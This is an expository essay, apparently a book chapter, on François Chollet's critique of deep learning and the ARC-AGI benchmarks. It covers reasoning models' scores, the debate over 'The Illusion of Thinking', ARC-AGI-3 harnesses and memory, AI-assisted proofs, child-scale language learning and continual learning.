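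Chollet also speculated about how o3 worked, which OpenAI had not disclosed. He thought it searched through possible chains of thought, each acting as a program written in ordinary language, with a second model evaluating which were promising. He saw two weaknesses compared with the program search he had long recommended. A computer cannot run such a program to check it against the examples, and he believed the system depended on chains of thought written by human experts. Not all reasoning models have the second weakness. In January 2025, DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model that had learned to write long chains of thought from reinforcement learning on checkable answers alone.

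### ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize released a harder test, ARC-AGI-2, on March 24, 2025. It has the same format, but its puzzles need several steps of reasoning and are harder to solve by brute-force search. A person could solve most of the older puzzles almost instantly, according to Chollet, while the new ones took people five minutes on average.

Scores fell back to near zero on the second test. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* summarizes a 2025 talk in which Chollet said that ordinary language models such as GPT-4.5 scored 0% and o3 scored 1 to 2%. In his book, he gives o3's score as in the "low double digits" on a reasonable budget. The two figures may refer to different versions or budgets, but both are far below o3's 76% on the first test. In December 2024, he had predicted that o3 might score under 30%.

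The 2025 contest used this test. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the contest offered $700,000 for reaching 85% and allowed each entry four graphics processors and no internet access. Nobody won that prize, and the best team, NVARC, scored 24.03%. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that NVARC generated more than 100,000 artificial puzzles for training by mixing concepts from existing ones, then let several solvers vote on the answers. One solver was a small network that repeatedly revised its proposed answer.

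Chollet and colleagues, in their report on the 2025 contest, saw such repeated revision as the main theme of the year. They called it a refinement loop, in which a system changes a program or a model a little at a time, guided by a signal about how well the last version did. But part of NVARC's skill came from generating puzzles in bulk. Even if the test puzzles were new, this was a way of gaining skill from data, as Chollet had described in 2019.

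Scores rose much faster without the contest's limits on computing. By March 2026, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* listed a system that combined different commercial models and scored 72.9% on ARC-AGI-2 at $38.90 a puzzle. The same system scored 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at $11.40 a puzzle, which was higher than o3's best score at a small fraction of the cost. Chollet's objection about cost had therefore become much weaker for the older test within about a year.

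### One mapping, run in a loop

At each step, a reasoning model computes a learned mapping f from all the tokens so far to probabilities for the next one. A short program then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs f again. The mapping is continuous, but picking a token is not. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.501 and 0.499, a tiny change in those probabilities can change which one is picked, and everything the model writes afterwards may be different.

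One can argue that this is still deep learning. All the knowledge is in the weights, and gradient descent put it there. The program around the network is a few lines long and contains no rules for solving problems. GPT-3 ran in the same loop, and nobody thought it was a different kind of system. R1 and V3 also have the same network design and differ only in their training. So Chollet's claim that o3's improvement "proves that architecture is everything" was wrong, at least about reasoning models in general. Test-time training fits this view even better, since it is just more gradient descent.

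One reason to call a reasoning model a different kind of system is that Chollet's 2017 argument was about continuous mappings, and the whole loop, in which each token the model generates is fed back in as input, is not one. The model can also use a hundred tokens on one problem and fifty thousand on another, and the formal results on written steps show how much this adds to what a transformer can compute. On ARC-AGI-1, scale alone had achieved little, but o3 reached 76% by reasoning and making several attempts. Chollet therefore describes o3 as program search guided by deep learning, which is close to what he recommended in 2017.

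Both descriptions are accurate, and the choice between them mostly affects how one judges the 2017 claim. If "deep learning" means a single pass through a fixed network, the claim has held up fairly well, but it now applies to one component of the systems people use. If it means networks that learn by gradient descent, the claim that they could not learn to program or to reason step by step was wrong. The narrow reading risks making the claim impossible to disprove, because a system could stop counting as deep learning whenever it succeeds. Chollet partly avoids this problem because he described in advance the kind of system he expected to work. However, he expected it to need explicit programming operations, and reasoning models do much of this work in ordinary text.

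### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking* argued that the new models' reasoning broke down on problems that were longer but no different in kind. Shojaee and colleagues used four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step:

- In Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of n disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
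- In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row have to change sides by sliding and jumping. With n of each color, this takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there.
- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

The models had to write out every move, and a simulator checked the list. On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium ones, reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. In Tower of Hanoi, reasoning models began to fail at 7 or 8 disks. Near that point, they also began to write shorter reasoning, though they were well below their output limit.

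Two other results seemed especially damaging. Giving the models the exact procedure for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping did not help, even though they then only had to follow it. The length of a solution also did not predict where they would fail. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved Tower of Hanoi with 5 disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with 3 pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that larger River Crossing puzzles were rare on the web, so the model had seen few of them in training. This explanation fits Chollet's view that a language model's success depends on how familiar a problem is, not how hard it is.

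### Output limits and impossible puzzles

Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which credits the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing. The reply made three main objections.

The strongest objection was that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs can't get across in a boat that holds three people, yet models had received a score of zero for failing to do it. Shojaee and colleagues dropped these cases from a revised version of their paper, but pointed out that most models had already failed with three pairs, where a solution exists.

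Lawsen also argued that the models reached their output limits. But by Lawsen's own estimate of 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens is enough for 12 disks, and the models failed at about 8. Lawsen replied that they chose to stop early, and quoted one that wrote, "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Stopping early explains some failures but not the wrong moves. Shojaee and colleagues reported that with 8 disks, the first illegal move typically came at about move 40 of the 255 required.

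Finally, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and nearly all the programs worked. He ran only a few trials, and, as Shojaee and colleagues objected, the program is a standard textbook exercise that a model could reproduce from memory. Still, the result shows that the models could state the rule they had failed to carry out step by step.

### Small errors over many moves

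As with long multiplications, occasional slips could explain part of the collapse. Suppose a model gets each move right 99.5% of the time, whatever the size of the puzzle:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of no error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 86% |
| 7 | 127 | 53% |
| 8 | 255 | 28% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.6% |

Accuracy drops sharply even though the model's method has not changed. Shojaee and colleagues replied that R1 still failed when it always picked its most probable token. That rules out bad luck in picking tokens, but the most probable token can also be wrong.

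*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this explanation by keeping the number of disks at 10 and varying only how many moves the model had to write. It also gave the disks random labels so that memorized solutions would not help. Accuracy collapsed as the number of moves grew, following a curve consistent with small random errors building up. But a constant error rate cannot fully explain the failures. A model that nearly always gets 31 moves right with 5 disks should seldom fail by move 40 with 8 disks, so extra disks probably make each move harder as well.

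In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so that output length could not be the problem. The model still began to fail at around 8 disks. Two copies working together did worse and often moved disks back and forth without making progress.

On River Crossing puzzles that have a solution, the same model got 100 pairs across with a boat for four. This case is long but simple, because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others over, one pair at a time. That takes 99 trips across and 98 back, and no actor is ever without their agent. The model had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work and the solver has to search for one. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues ran each case only ten times, but this pattern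 is hard to explain by solution length alone.

If small errors are the problem, checking each step should fix it. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) applied this approach to Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. A 90% chance of finishing requires an error rate of about one in ten million moves, far lower than any language model achieves alone. The paper's system split the task into single moves, gave each to a separate language model call, and took votes among the answers. It finished without an error. Its designers had decided how to divide the task, so the result demonstrates reliable execution but not the discovery of a method.

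Researchers were still reporting such collapses in 2026. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) treats a sudden drop in accuracy as a sign that a model is matching patterns instead of reasoning. But the table above shows the same drop for a model that is assumed to follow the right procedure and occasionally make a mistake. A person writing out 1,023 moves by hand would probably make mistakes too, but Shojaee and colleagues did not test people.

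### What AI researchers expected in March 2025

Others shared Chollet's doubt that scale would be enough. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published a report on the future of the field that included a survey of its community. Asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, 76% of respondents answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

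This figure describes the respondents to one survey, though people often cite it as the view of AI experts on large language models. According to AAAI (2025), 475 people took part, about 20% of them students. Two thirds worked mainly at universities and 19% in corporate research, so employees of the companies building the largest models made up a small share. Respondents chose which topics to answer. Only about 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% those on robots and other embodied AI, so the 76% may rest on far fewer than 475 people.

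The question covered all current approaches, not just language models or neural networks, and left respondents to decide what counted as scaling up. A respondent who regarded o3 as a new idea rather than more scaling could therefore answer "unlikely" and still expect reasoning models to achieve a great deal. In a separate question on reasoning, 61.8% estimated that symbolic techniques (explicit rules and logic) would have to make up at least half of a system with human-level reasoning. The panel prepared its report between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when o1 and o3 appeared, so many respondents had had little time to see what reasoning models could do.

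## Unfamiliar games, open mathematical problems and software in 2026

A year after that survey, the best systems did well on both sets of ARC puzzles, but the ARC Prize Foundation released a new test on which they scored close to zero. Each ARC puzzle comes with a few solved examples. *ARC-AGI-3*, the paper that introduced the new test in spring 2026, describes 135 small video games with no examples, instructions or stated goal. A player has to find out what the controls do and how to win by playing.

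### Games without rules

Each game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colors. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine what the player has learned so far. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes one game as a kind of maze with guards and moving patrols.

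The designers relied on the same core knowledge as the first ARC puzzles and left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They also wanted the games to differ from each other. They judged that two games were probably too similar if one program could play both and was no more than half as long as two separate programs combined.

The foundation published 25 of the games and kept 110 secret, half for testing commercial models and half for its contest. The secret games are harder and have few mechanics in common with the public ones. The foundation designed them this way because of a problem with the older puzzles. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 on those puzzles, the model's reasoning included "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". These are ARC's color codes, but the prompt did not mention ARC or specify which number stood for which color. The foundation suspects that developers,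 deliberately or not, had trained their models on so many ARC-like puzzles that the models hardly needed to adapt to the test. Chollet said in 2017 that networks depend on dense sampling. Such training would provide it, so high scores on the older puzzles are weaker evidence against him than they seem.

A system's score on a level depends on how many actions it needs:

level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

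Here a is the number of actions the system took and h is the number a typical person took. If the person needed 10 actions and the system needed 100, the system scores (10/100)² = 1%. With 20 actions it would score 25%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can think for any length of time without lowering its score. In official runs, the foundation stops a model that has used five times the human number of actions, so the run in the first example would end after 50 actions with a score of zero.

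Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the total and the last is worth a third. A model that finished only the first level, at human pace, would score 6.7% on that game. If it did this in one of 13 games and scored zero on the rest, its overall score would be about 0.5%.

The foundation redefined h within weeks of the launch. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that h was at first the number of actions taken by the second-best player, and that one lucky early choice could make this number very hard to match. h is now the median number of actions among players who completed the level. The foundation also raised the maximum level score from 1 to 1.15, so that one poor level would lower the overall score less. Together, the changes raised human and AI scores by about half a percentage point. But no AI system could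 finish many levels at the time, and the easier baseline may have a larger effect on the score of a system that finishes them all.

The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game completed it. Of 342 attempts at the public games, 145 (42%) succeeded. All ten players finished the easiest game, while only 2 of 14 finished one of the hardest. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on these games, so a score of 100% is well above what an average person would get.

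### From 0.5% to 100%

Official scores on the secret games rose very quickly:

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

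The Opus 5 score comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December scores come from *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report by Faisal (2026) on the foundation's latest results.

The two columns refer to two harnesses, which are programs that show the model each screen and carry out its moves. The Standard harness gives the model a record of earlier screens and its own visible replies, but not its private reasoning. It prompts the model to write down anything worth remembering, because it drops the oldest part of the record when the record gets too long. The Provider Adapter preserves the private reasoning from one move to the next, and replaces the old part of an overlong record with a summary (compaction). Both harnesses belong to the foundation, but the Provider Adapter relies on memory features that developers such as OpenAI and Google provide for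 their own models.

The second harness came out of a dispute. In July, OpenAI's researchers wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out each game again at every move, because it had access to its earlier moves but not the reasoning behind them. When they turned on both memory features, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. Chollet accepted the point and, according to The Decoder, considered such settings fair as long as nobody had developed them for ARC-AGI-3 and every customer could use them. The foundation had said at launch that its official scores would not involve a harness, but it now publishes results with both harnesses.

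With the Standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning the foundation allowed it. With the Provider Adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at all six reasoning settings. The "none" setting should leave little private reasoning to preserve, but the Provider Adapter still raised Astra's score there from 35.2% to 96.7%. This suggests that the summaries accounted for much of the improvement.

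Lencevicius (2026) tested this more directly in *When the harness decides success*. In one experiment, a small OpenAI model saw a fact early in a task and needed it much later, after the harness had dropped that part of the record. The model always answered correctly when it could look the fact up again, but only 7.5% of the time when it could not, which is about chance with ten options. A model can lose the rules of a game in the same way, because it has worked them out itself and has nowhere to look them up.

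Lencevicius then ran Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four ARC-AGI-3 games, where the two harnesses differed by 63 percentage points. Summarizing old turns instead of dropping them closed 43% of this gap. Combining summaries with the invitation to take notes closed 86%, without preserving any private reasoning. These shares are rough because Lencevicius counted only one run of each version per game.

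Most of the gap therefore seems to come from memory, not from an inability to work out the rules. The people in the foundation's tests remembered their thoughts between moves, so the Provider Adapter gives the fairer comparison. The foundation still believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, where a model has to judge what it will need later. Astra was much worse at judging this than at learning the games.

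### Help from people, and from the harness

Some developers went further and designed harnesses around a strategy. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write the rules of each game as a program, test the program against everything they had seen and use it to plan their moves. Two Claude models reached 99% on the public games this way in the summer, when the best verified score on the secret games was still 7.8%. NVIDIA (2026) reported that its agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%.

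The people who chose the strategy supplied part of the skill behind these results, so the foundation keeps the results off its official leaderboard. It had hired researchers to build harnesses while looking at only three of the public games, and then tried the harnesses on the others. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. Zeng and colleagues' strategy is more general, since forming and testing hypotheses is useful almost anywhere, but people who come to the foundation's test center think of this without being told.

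A harness can also improve play without helping a model build up skill from one game to the next. In *Continual-ARC* (2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 25.8% of the levels in a series of games on its own and 65.8% with a harness. Wiping what the harness had saved did not change the result, so its notes from earlier tasks had not helped measurably.

### Fewer moves than people

With the Provider Adapter and the most reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels in ARC Prize's games, and 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. In 2017, by contrast, Chollet had imagined a network that would have to die thousands of times before it could cross a city on foot. ARC Prize found that the best models play about as efficiently as people once they have worked out how a game works. It had expected the number of actions to keep separating people from AI even after AI systems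 could finish the games.

After Astra's result, Chollet said he had expected a leading model to master the games in about a year, depending on how much developers targeted them, but that it had taken about half that time. He added that the new models would challenge views people had formed from earlier models.

The condition he mentioned makes the result harder to interpret. If a developer trains a model on thousands of similar games, the model has much of its skill before the test begins. Under Chollet's 2019 formula, that experience counts against it. The differences between the public and secret games make such training less useful but do not rule it out. Astra was also trained on far more text about video games than any person has read. The human players, however, were adults with decades of experience, and nobody has measured how much of it they used.

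Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per attempt. Chollet's formula doesn't account for this difference, just as it didn't for o3.

The foundation called Astra a "step-function change" in what leading models can do, but did not call it AGI. The games have fixed rules and a definite end, and the same move in the same situation always has the same effect, which is rarely true outside a game.

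### Open models without internet access

Nobody outside OpenAI can examine how Astra works. The foundation's 2026 contest reveals more about how a system can get such results, because the winners had to publish their methods. Entries had to run offline on limited hardware, so they could not send the problems to a commercial model.

The results of the ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 contests came out on December 4. According to Faisal, Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25% on the secret puzzles, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner, and three other teams also passed 85%. The company Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. A much smaller network, with 76 million weights and trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard.

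*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3. These scores come from the contest's public leaderboards, so they are not directly comparable with the winners' final scores. The system uses Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open language model with 176 billion weights. At the usual 16 bits per weight, it would take up about 352 gigabytes, far too much for the contest's hardware. At three bits per weight, it would take up 66 gigabytes. The team removed some of the network's parts, stored most of the rest at three bits per weight, and then trained the compressed model to behave like the original.

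On an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, several copies of the model work separately. Each one writes programs that might turn the input grids into the output grids and runs them on the examples. Another copy then inspects their solutions and revises the proposed answers.

On an ARC-AGI-3 game, the model makes a few moves at a time to test an idea about the rules. It keeps files listing the rules it has confirmed, the ideas it has ruled out and scripts it can reuse. The files remain available after the model's record of the game grows too long to keep. The weights do not change in response to the test games, so everything the system learns about a game is in its current text and its files.

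Some of the team's submissions used weights further trained by reinforcement learning on records of earlier play. Frieder concludes that the scores came from many design and training choices rather than from any single component.

This is fairly close to what Chollet proposed in 2017, because a deep network suggests programs and a computer runs them. The winning entry in the 2020 contest also searched for programs, but its author had to write the operations by hand, whereas a language model can write whatever operation a puzzle seems to need. Chollet did not foresee that a network trained to predict text would write the programs.

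### Symbols written by a network

When Astra played with the Standard harness, the foundation could read the notes Astra left for itself. Many were in a compact notation that Astra had made up for the game. In a game with colored mechanisms that grow and shrink, one note read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". This is a plan with three steps in a fixed order, where 8 and 10 are color codes. In another game, Astra wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which records the player's position and direction and that the player is carrying nothing.

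Astra got further when the foundation also tested it in a harness that let it run code. The harness, described in *PRO-LONG* (2026), stores a complete log of the game and lets the model search it with programs. For the maze game, Astra first wrote a program to find paths, then added others to fight guards, predict patrols, and compare its predictions with what happened on the screen. In PRO-LONG's own tests with other models, most of the benefit came from access to the full log, and extra tools for taking notes added little.

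Marcus had argued since before 2018 that networks need explicit variables and symbols. In his "Hot take on GPT-6 Astra", he called it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds and manipulates symbolic models of the world. The forum user gleem posted the excerpt in *On Progress Toward AGI*.

He is right that the notes have the features he asked for. P is a variable that can stand for any position, including positions Astra has never seen, and a rule about P applies to all of them. Lencevicius's experiment also suggests that written notes are useful, at least for another model, although it shows only that they help as memory. Plain English sentences might have worked just as well.

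But Marcus wanted engineers to combine networks with symbolic programs, and here a network produced the symbols itself. Nobody gave Astra a notation with slots for position and direction. It learned from text, which is full of algebra and code, and from whatever further training OpenAI gave it. This supports Botvinick and colleagues, who in 2017 wanted systems to learn such models themselves. When Astra runs its own Python code, the system is a hybrid, because an ordinary program does the exact calculation. When it only reads its notes, the network also has to apply the rules. Astra's private reasoning is hidden, so the visible notes may not show how it chose its moves.

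Symbolic methods that use no neural network have not kept up. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built one such program, which searches for short rules. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles for less than a hundredth of a cent each. Combined with the winning entry from 2025, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. They see this as evidence that the two approaches work better together, and do not want the field to return to symbols alone. Their result also shows how much of the 91.25% depends on networks.

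### Proofs of open problems

In 2017, Chollet listed programming, long-term planning and applying the scientific method among the things that deep learning could not do with any amount of data. A system that writes programs to test its own hypotheses about a game, and then plans many moves ahead, does a simple version of all three. A mathematical problem that has been open for decades is a more demanding test of novelty, because nobody has written down an answer for a model to retrieve.

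One such problem was the cycle double cover conjecture, which OpenAI lists among the problems that GPT-5.6 Sol has solved. The conjecture concerns networks of points joined by lines, where removing any one line never cuts off one part from another. It states that every such network has a set of loops that together run along each line exactly twice. In a cube, for example, the borders of the six faces form such a set because each edge belongs to two faces. The difficulty was to prove the conjecture for every such network, including those that nobody can draw so neatly on a surface.

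The most famous case is the Riemann hypothesis of 1859, which Levent Alpöge proved in November 2026 working with Claude. It concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero, which determine how far the number of primes below a given value can differ from a simple estimate. Faisal reports that the foundation mentioned this proof alongside one by OpenAI about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, for fluids acted on by an outside force. The foundation thinks the proofs draw on the same abilities as its games, namely setting goals, planning, remembering and exploring.

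These results are hard to reconcile with the view that models only retrieve stored programs. They fit better with Chollet's later view that reasoning systems recombine what they know, since a new proof can consist entirely of known techniques in a new order. Human mathematicians often work this way too. The Riemann result came from a person and a model working together, so the proof alone does not show what Claude would have done without Alpöge.

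### What automatic checking makes possible

A proof's correctness does not depend on who found it. Mathematicians can check it line by line. If it is written in a formal language, a program called a proof checker can confirm that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. People then need to check that the formal statement means what they intended, which is usually much less work than checking the whole argument.

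Software is similar, although tests can miss errors. Models now write most of the software at some AI companies. Codex had a description of what each function should do. Astra had none in the foundation's games, so it had to work out from the screen what its programs should do. It could test them by comparing their predictions with the next screen.

Checking results provides the rewards for reinforcement learning during training, and afterwards it allows a system to make many attempts and keep the one that works. No comparable check exists for a business strategy or a diplomatic proposal, where the outcome may take years to appear and people may still disagree about whether it was good.

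In April 2026, ARC-AGI-3 listed two conditions under which reasoning models can automate a kind of work. The model must already know enough about the subject, and the subject must provide exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. The paper argued from the first condition that these models were still bound to their training in a way that people are not. Astra's later success weakens that argument, because the games were meant to require almost no knowledge of any subject. It does not weaken the second condition, because a game also gives exact feedback by showing the result of each move and starting a new level when the player succeeds.

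People also chose the problems. Riemann wrote down his hypothesis long before anyone could prove it, and deciding it was worth asking was a contribution to mathematics. The foundation said in December that AI can now work exhaustively through open problems once someone has stated them formally. Its next test, ARC-AGI-4, is due in early 2027 and will consist of tasks that require a new idea rather than a known one.

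## Remaining gaps between these systems and people, and the designs meant to close them

The systems that mastered unfamiliar games and proved old conjectures still fall short of people. They need far more data, mostly stop learning once training ends, are poor at judging which research is worth doing, and have trouble with the physical world. Some researchers want to close these gaps with new designs, while others expect larger and better-trained versions of present systems to close them.

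### Words heard and words read

By age three, a child has heard at most about 30 to 40 million words, according to *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026). By 13, the total may be about 100 million. Meta trained Llama 3, a language model released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens (*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, 2026), or about 11.5 trillion words at 1.3 tokens per word. At 100 million words every 13 years, a child would need about 1.5 million years to hear that many.

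Networks can learn some grammar from less text than that. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) tested a network with 410 million weights on sentences with and without grammatical errors. The network scored 80.5%, compared with about 50% for guessing. It had trained on about 230 billion words, still more than 2,000 times as many as a 13-year-old has heard. The comparison is rough because children also see and touch the things people talk about, and get answers from adults.

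Researchers have therefore tried training networks on about as much language as a child hears. The annual BabyLM contest limits entrants to 100 million words, or 10 million in its stricter version. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues added a track covering English, Dutch and Chinese in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026). *Baby Scale* (2026) trained models on transcripts of what individual children heard between 6 and 36 months of age. These models made acceptable progress in grammar, but they improved more slowly on meaning and knowledge of the world than models trained on artificial text. In *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026), a model trained on 100,000 words from many children predicted new speech better than one trained on the same amount from a few, but the added variety had no clear effect on grammar.

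Frank looked at how learning speeds up as well as how much data it takes. His model gives the odds that a child says a particular word as

odds = e^(ξ − δ) · H · (t/a₀)^κ

where t is the child's age, a₀ is a fixed reference age, H is the number of waking hours over which words accumulate, ξ is how efficiently the child learns, and δ is how hard the word is. The exponent κ measures acceleration. If κ is 1, every hour of listening counts the same, and a child who is 10% older has 10% higher odds of saying the word. Frank fitted the model to parents' reports on 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. κ came out between 10.6 and 13.3, so growing 10% older multiplies the odds by about 2.7 to 3.6. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler can repeat "ibex" the day after a trip to the zoo.

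Frank then trained small language models on up to 24 million words of speech to children. Their κ was close to 1, with no sign of acceleration. This fits the scaling formula from the Chinchilla study, in which each doubling of the training text removes a fixed share of the loss caused by limited text. That share is about 22% with the corrected constants.

Frank suggests that children's word learning accelerates because their memory and processing speed improve as they grow, and because they learn how to learn, for example by using words they know to guess what a new one means. The order of the input is a less likely reason, since training language models on simpler text first has not helped them. But parents reported the words their children said, while a language model's score depends on how well it predicts a word, so part of the children's acceleration may come from learning to talk.

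Those who expect present methods to be enough can answer that all of this concerns learning from scratch. A large model has to do that only once, and can then learn some things very quickly. Astra, for example, usually needed fewer moves than the median person to get through ARC Prize's unfamiliar games. The web text might then be more fairly compared with evolution and childhood together than with childhood alone. Frank would reply that such quick learning typically appears only after vastly more data than any child receives. This need for data matters most where the data do not exist, as in a language with few written texts or a laboratory procedure that nobody has described.

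### The shortest program that fits

Chollet attributes deep learning's need for so much data to the way deep networks represent what they learn. In *Deep Learning with Python*, he distinguishes two ways of forming an abstraction. The first relies on degrees of similarity and requires many examples, as when someone who has seen many beetles groups similar ones together and compares a new beetle with a typical member of each group. The second can work from just two examples, as when a programmer notices that two functions contain exactly the same steps and writes one general function to replace them. Chollet thinks deep learning is very good at the first and almost incapable of the second.

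After leaving Google, he founded Ndea with Mike Knoop to build systems that do both, as reported in The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis*. The plan rests on the minimum description length principle, which prefers the explanation that makes the following sum smallest:

total length = length of the program + length of the corrections it needs

For parity, the odd-or-even problem that the small network at the start failed to solve, a list of the answers for the numbers from 0 to 9,999 takes 10,000 bits. The Python expression x % 2, which gives the remainder after dividing x by 2, has five characters, or 40 bits. If ten of the recorded answers are wrong, marking each one's position takes about 14 bits, so the program and its corrections take about 180 bits. The program also gives the right answer for 10,000 and every larger number.

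Finding such a program is the hard part because changing the 2 to a 3 changes many of the answers at once, and no slope shows which character to change next. Ndea therefore needs to replace gradient descent with another method, which it calls symbolic descent. In Chollet's design, deep networks would still guide the search. According to Summify's *François Chollet*, an automatic summary of a 2026 interview, he puts the chance that this approach succeeds at 10 to 15%, but thinks the possible gain justifies trying something different from everyone else.

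Smaller projects show some of what short programs can do. AlexNot, the purely symbolic ARC program by Case and Danger, keeps a population of candidate programs, changes them at random and favors those that compress the examples best. A puzzle takes about 30 seconds on an ordinary processor. A second version, AlexNot-ODE, recovered known differential equations in physics, biology and business from a few noisy measurements, which is closer to the scientific use that Chollet has in mind. However, Case and Danger supplied the pattern detectors that guide the search, basing them on the core knowledge behind the ARC puzzles, so part of AlexNot's skill came from people.

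Short descriptions do not have to be symbolic. ARC Prize gave an award to CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 weights. For each puzzle, it starts from random weights and trains by gradient descent on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles.

In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, the developer mvakde got further with an ordinary transformer that had no earlier training on text. It trained for an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card, using the solved examples from all the puzzles together. Training and testing cost 67 cents in total. The transformer scored 44% on the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, where people average 64%, and 7% on ARC-AGI-2.

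Two design choices accounted for much of the score. One gave the network each square's position in its grid instead of treating the squares as one long line, and the other gave each puzzle its own learned vector. Without either one, the score fell to 24%. Training on each puzzle separately lowered the score to 20%, the same as CompressARC, so about half of the result depended on sharing what the network learned between puzzles. The training also used rotated and recolored copies of the puzzles, which mvakde considers a form of cheating and would like to avoid.

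mvakde had expected to need new ideas to get this far, and now suspects that researchers underestimate deep learning. It is a fair point against Chollet, since 1,000 puzzles is very little data for a network that knows nothing else. But mvakde does not think large language models are efficient learners. In mvakde's view, their progress on ARC comes mainly from practice on artificial puzzles after the initial training, because models without this practice remain stuck at low scores.

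### Learning after training ends

A new employee gets better at the job over months, but a language model's weights usually stay the same for as long as it is in service. The model can learn during a task from the text in its context, or from a summary of that text after compaction. To use what it learned in later tasks, it depends on the notes it has saved.

Notes work well for facts and rules, such as a customer's address or what a key does in a game. They are less suited to skills that are hard to put into words. For example, no page of instructions could teach someone who had never seen a Burmese cat to recognize one as reliably as a trained network does. Saving notes also doesn't guarantee that a system will use them well, as the Continual-ARC experiments showed.

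An alternative is to keep training the model on what it encounters. But the same weights serve many purposes, so a training step on one example can spoil the answer to another, as it did in the exclusive-or network. Ordinary training repeats the old examples, which corrects such damage. If only new examples arrive, the damage builds up, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) measured how much a language model forgets when it is trained on new facts. When they trained all the weights, the model's score on general questions it could previously answer fell by 89%. It fell by 71% with LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

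The paper's own design gives the model a large table of memory slots, and each input uses only a few of them. Training changes only the slots that the new facts use much more than ordinary text does. The model learned the new facts equally well, and its score on the old questions fell by only 11%. This is a large improvement, but the test involved learning facts, which are the easiest thing to keep in notes instead.

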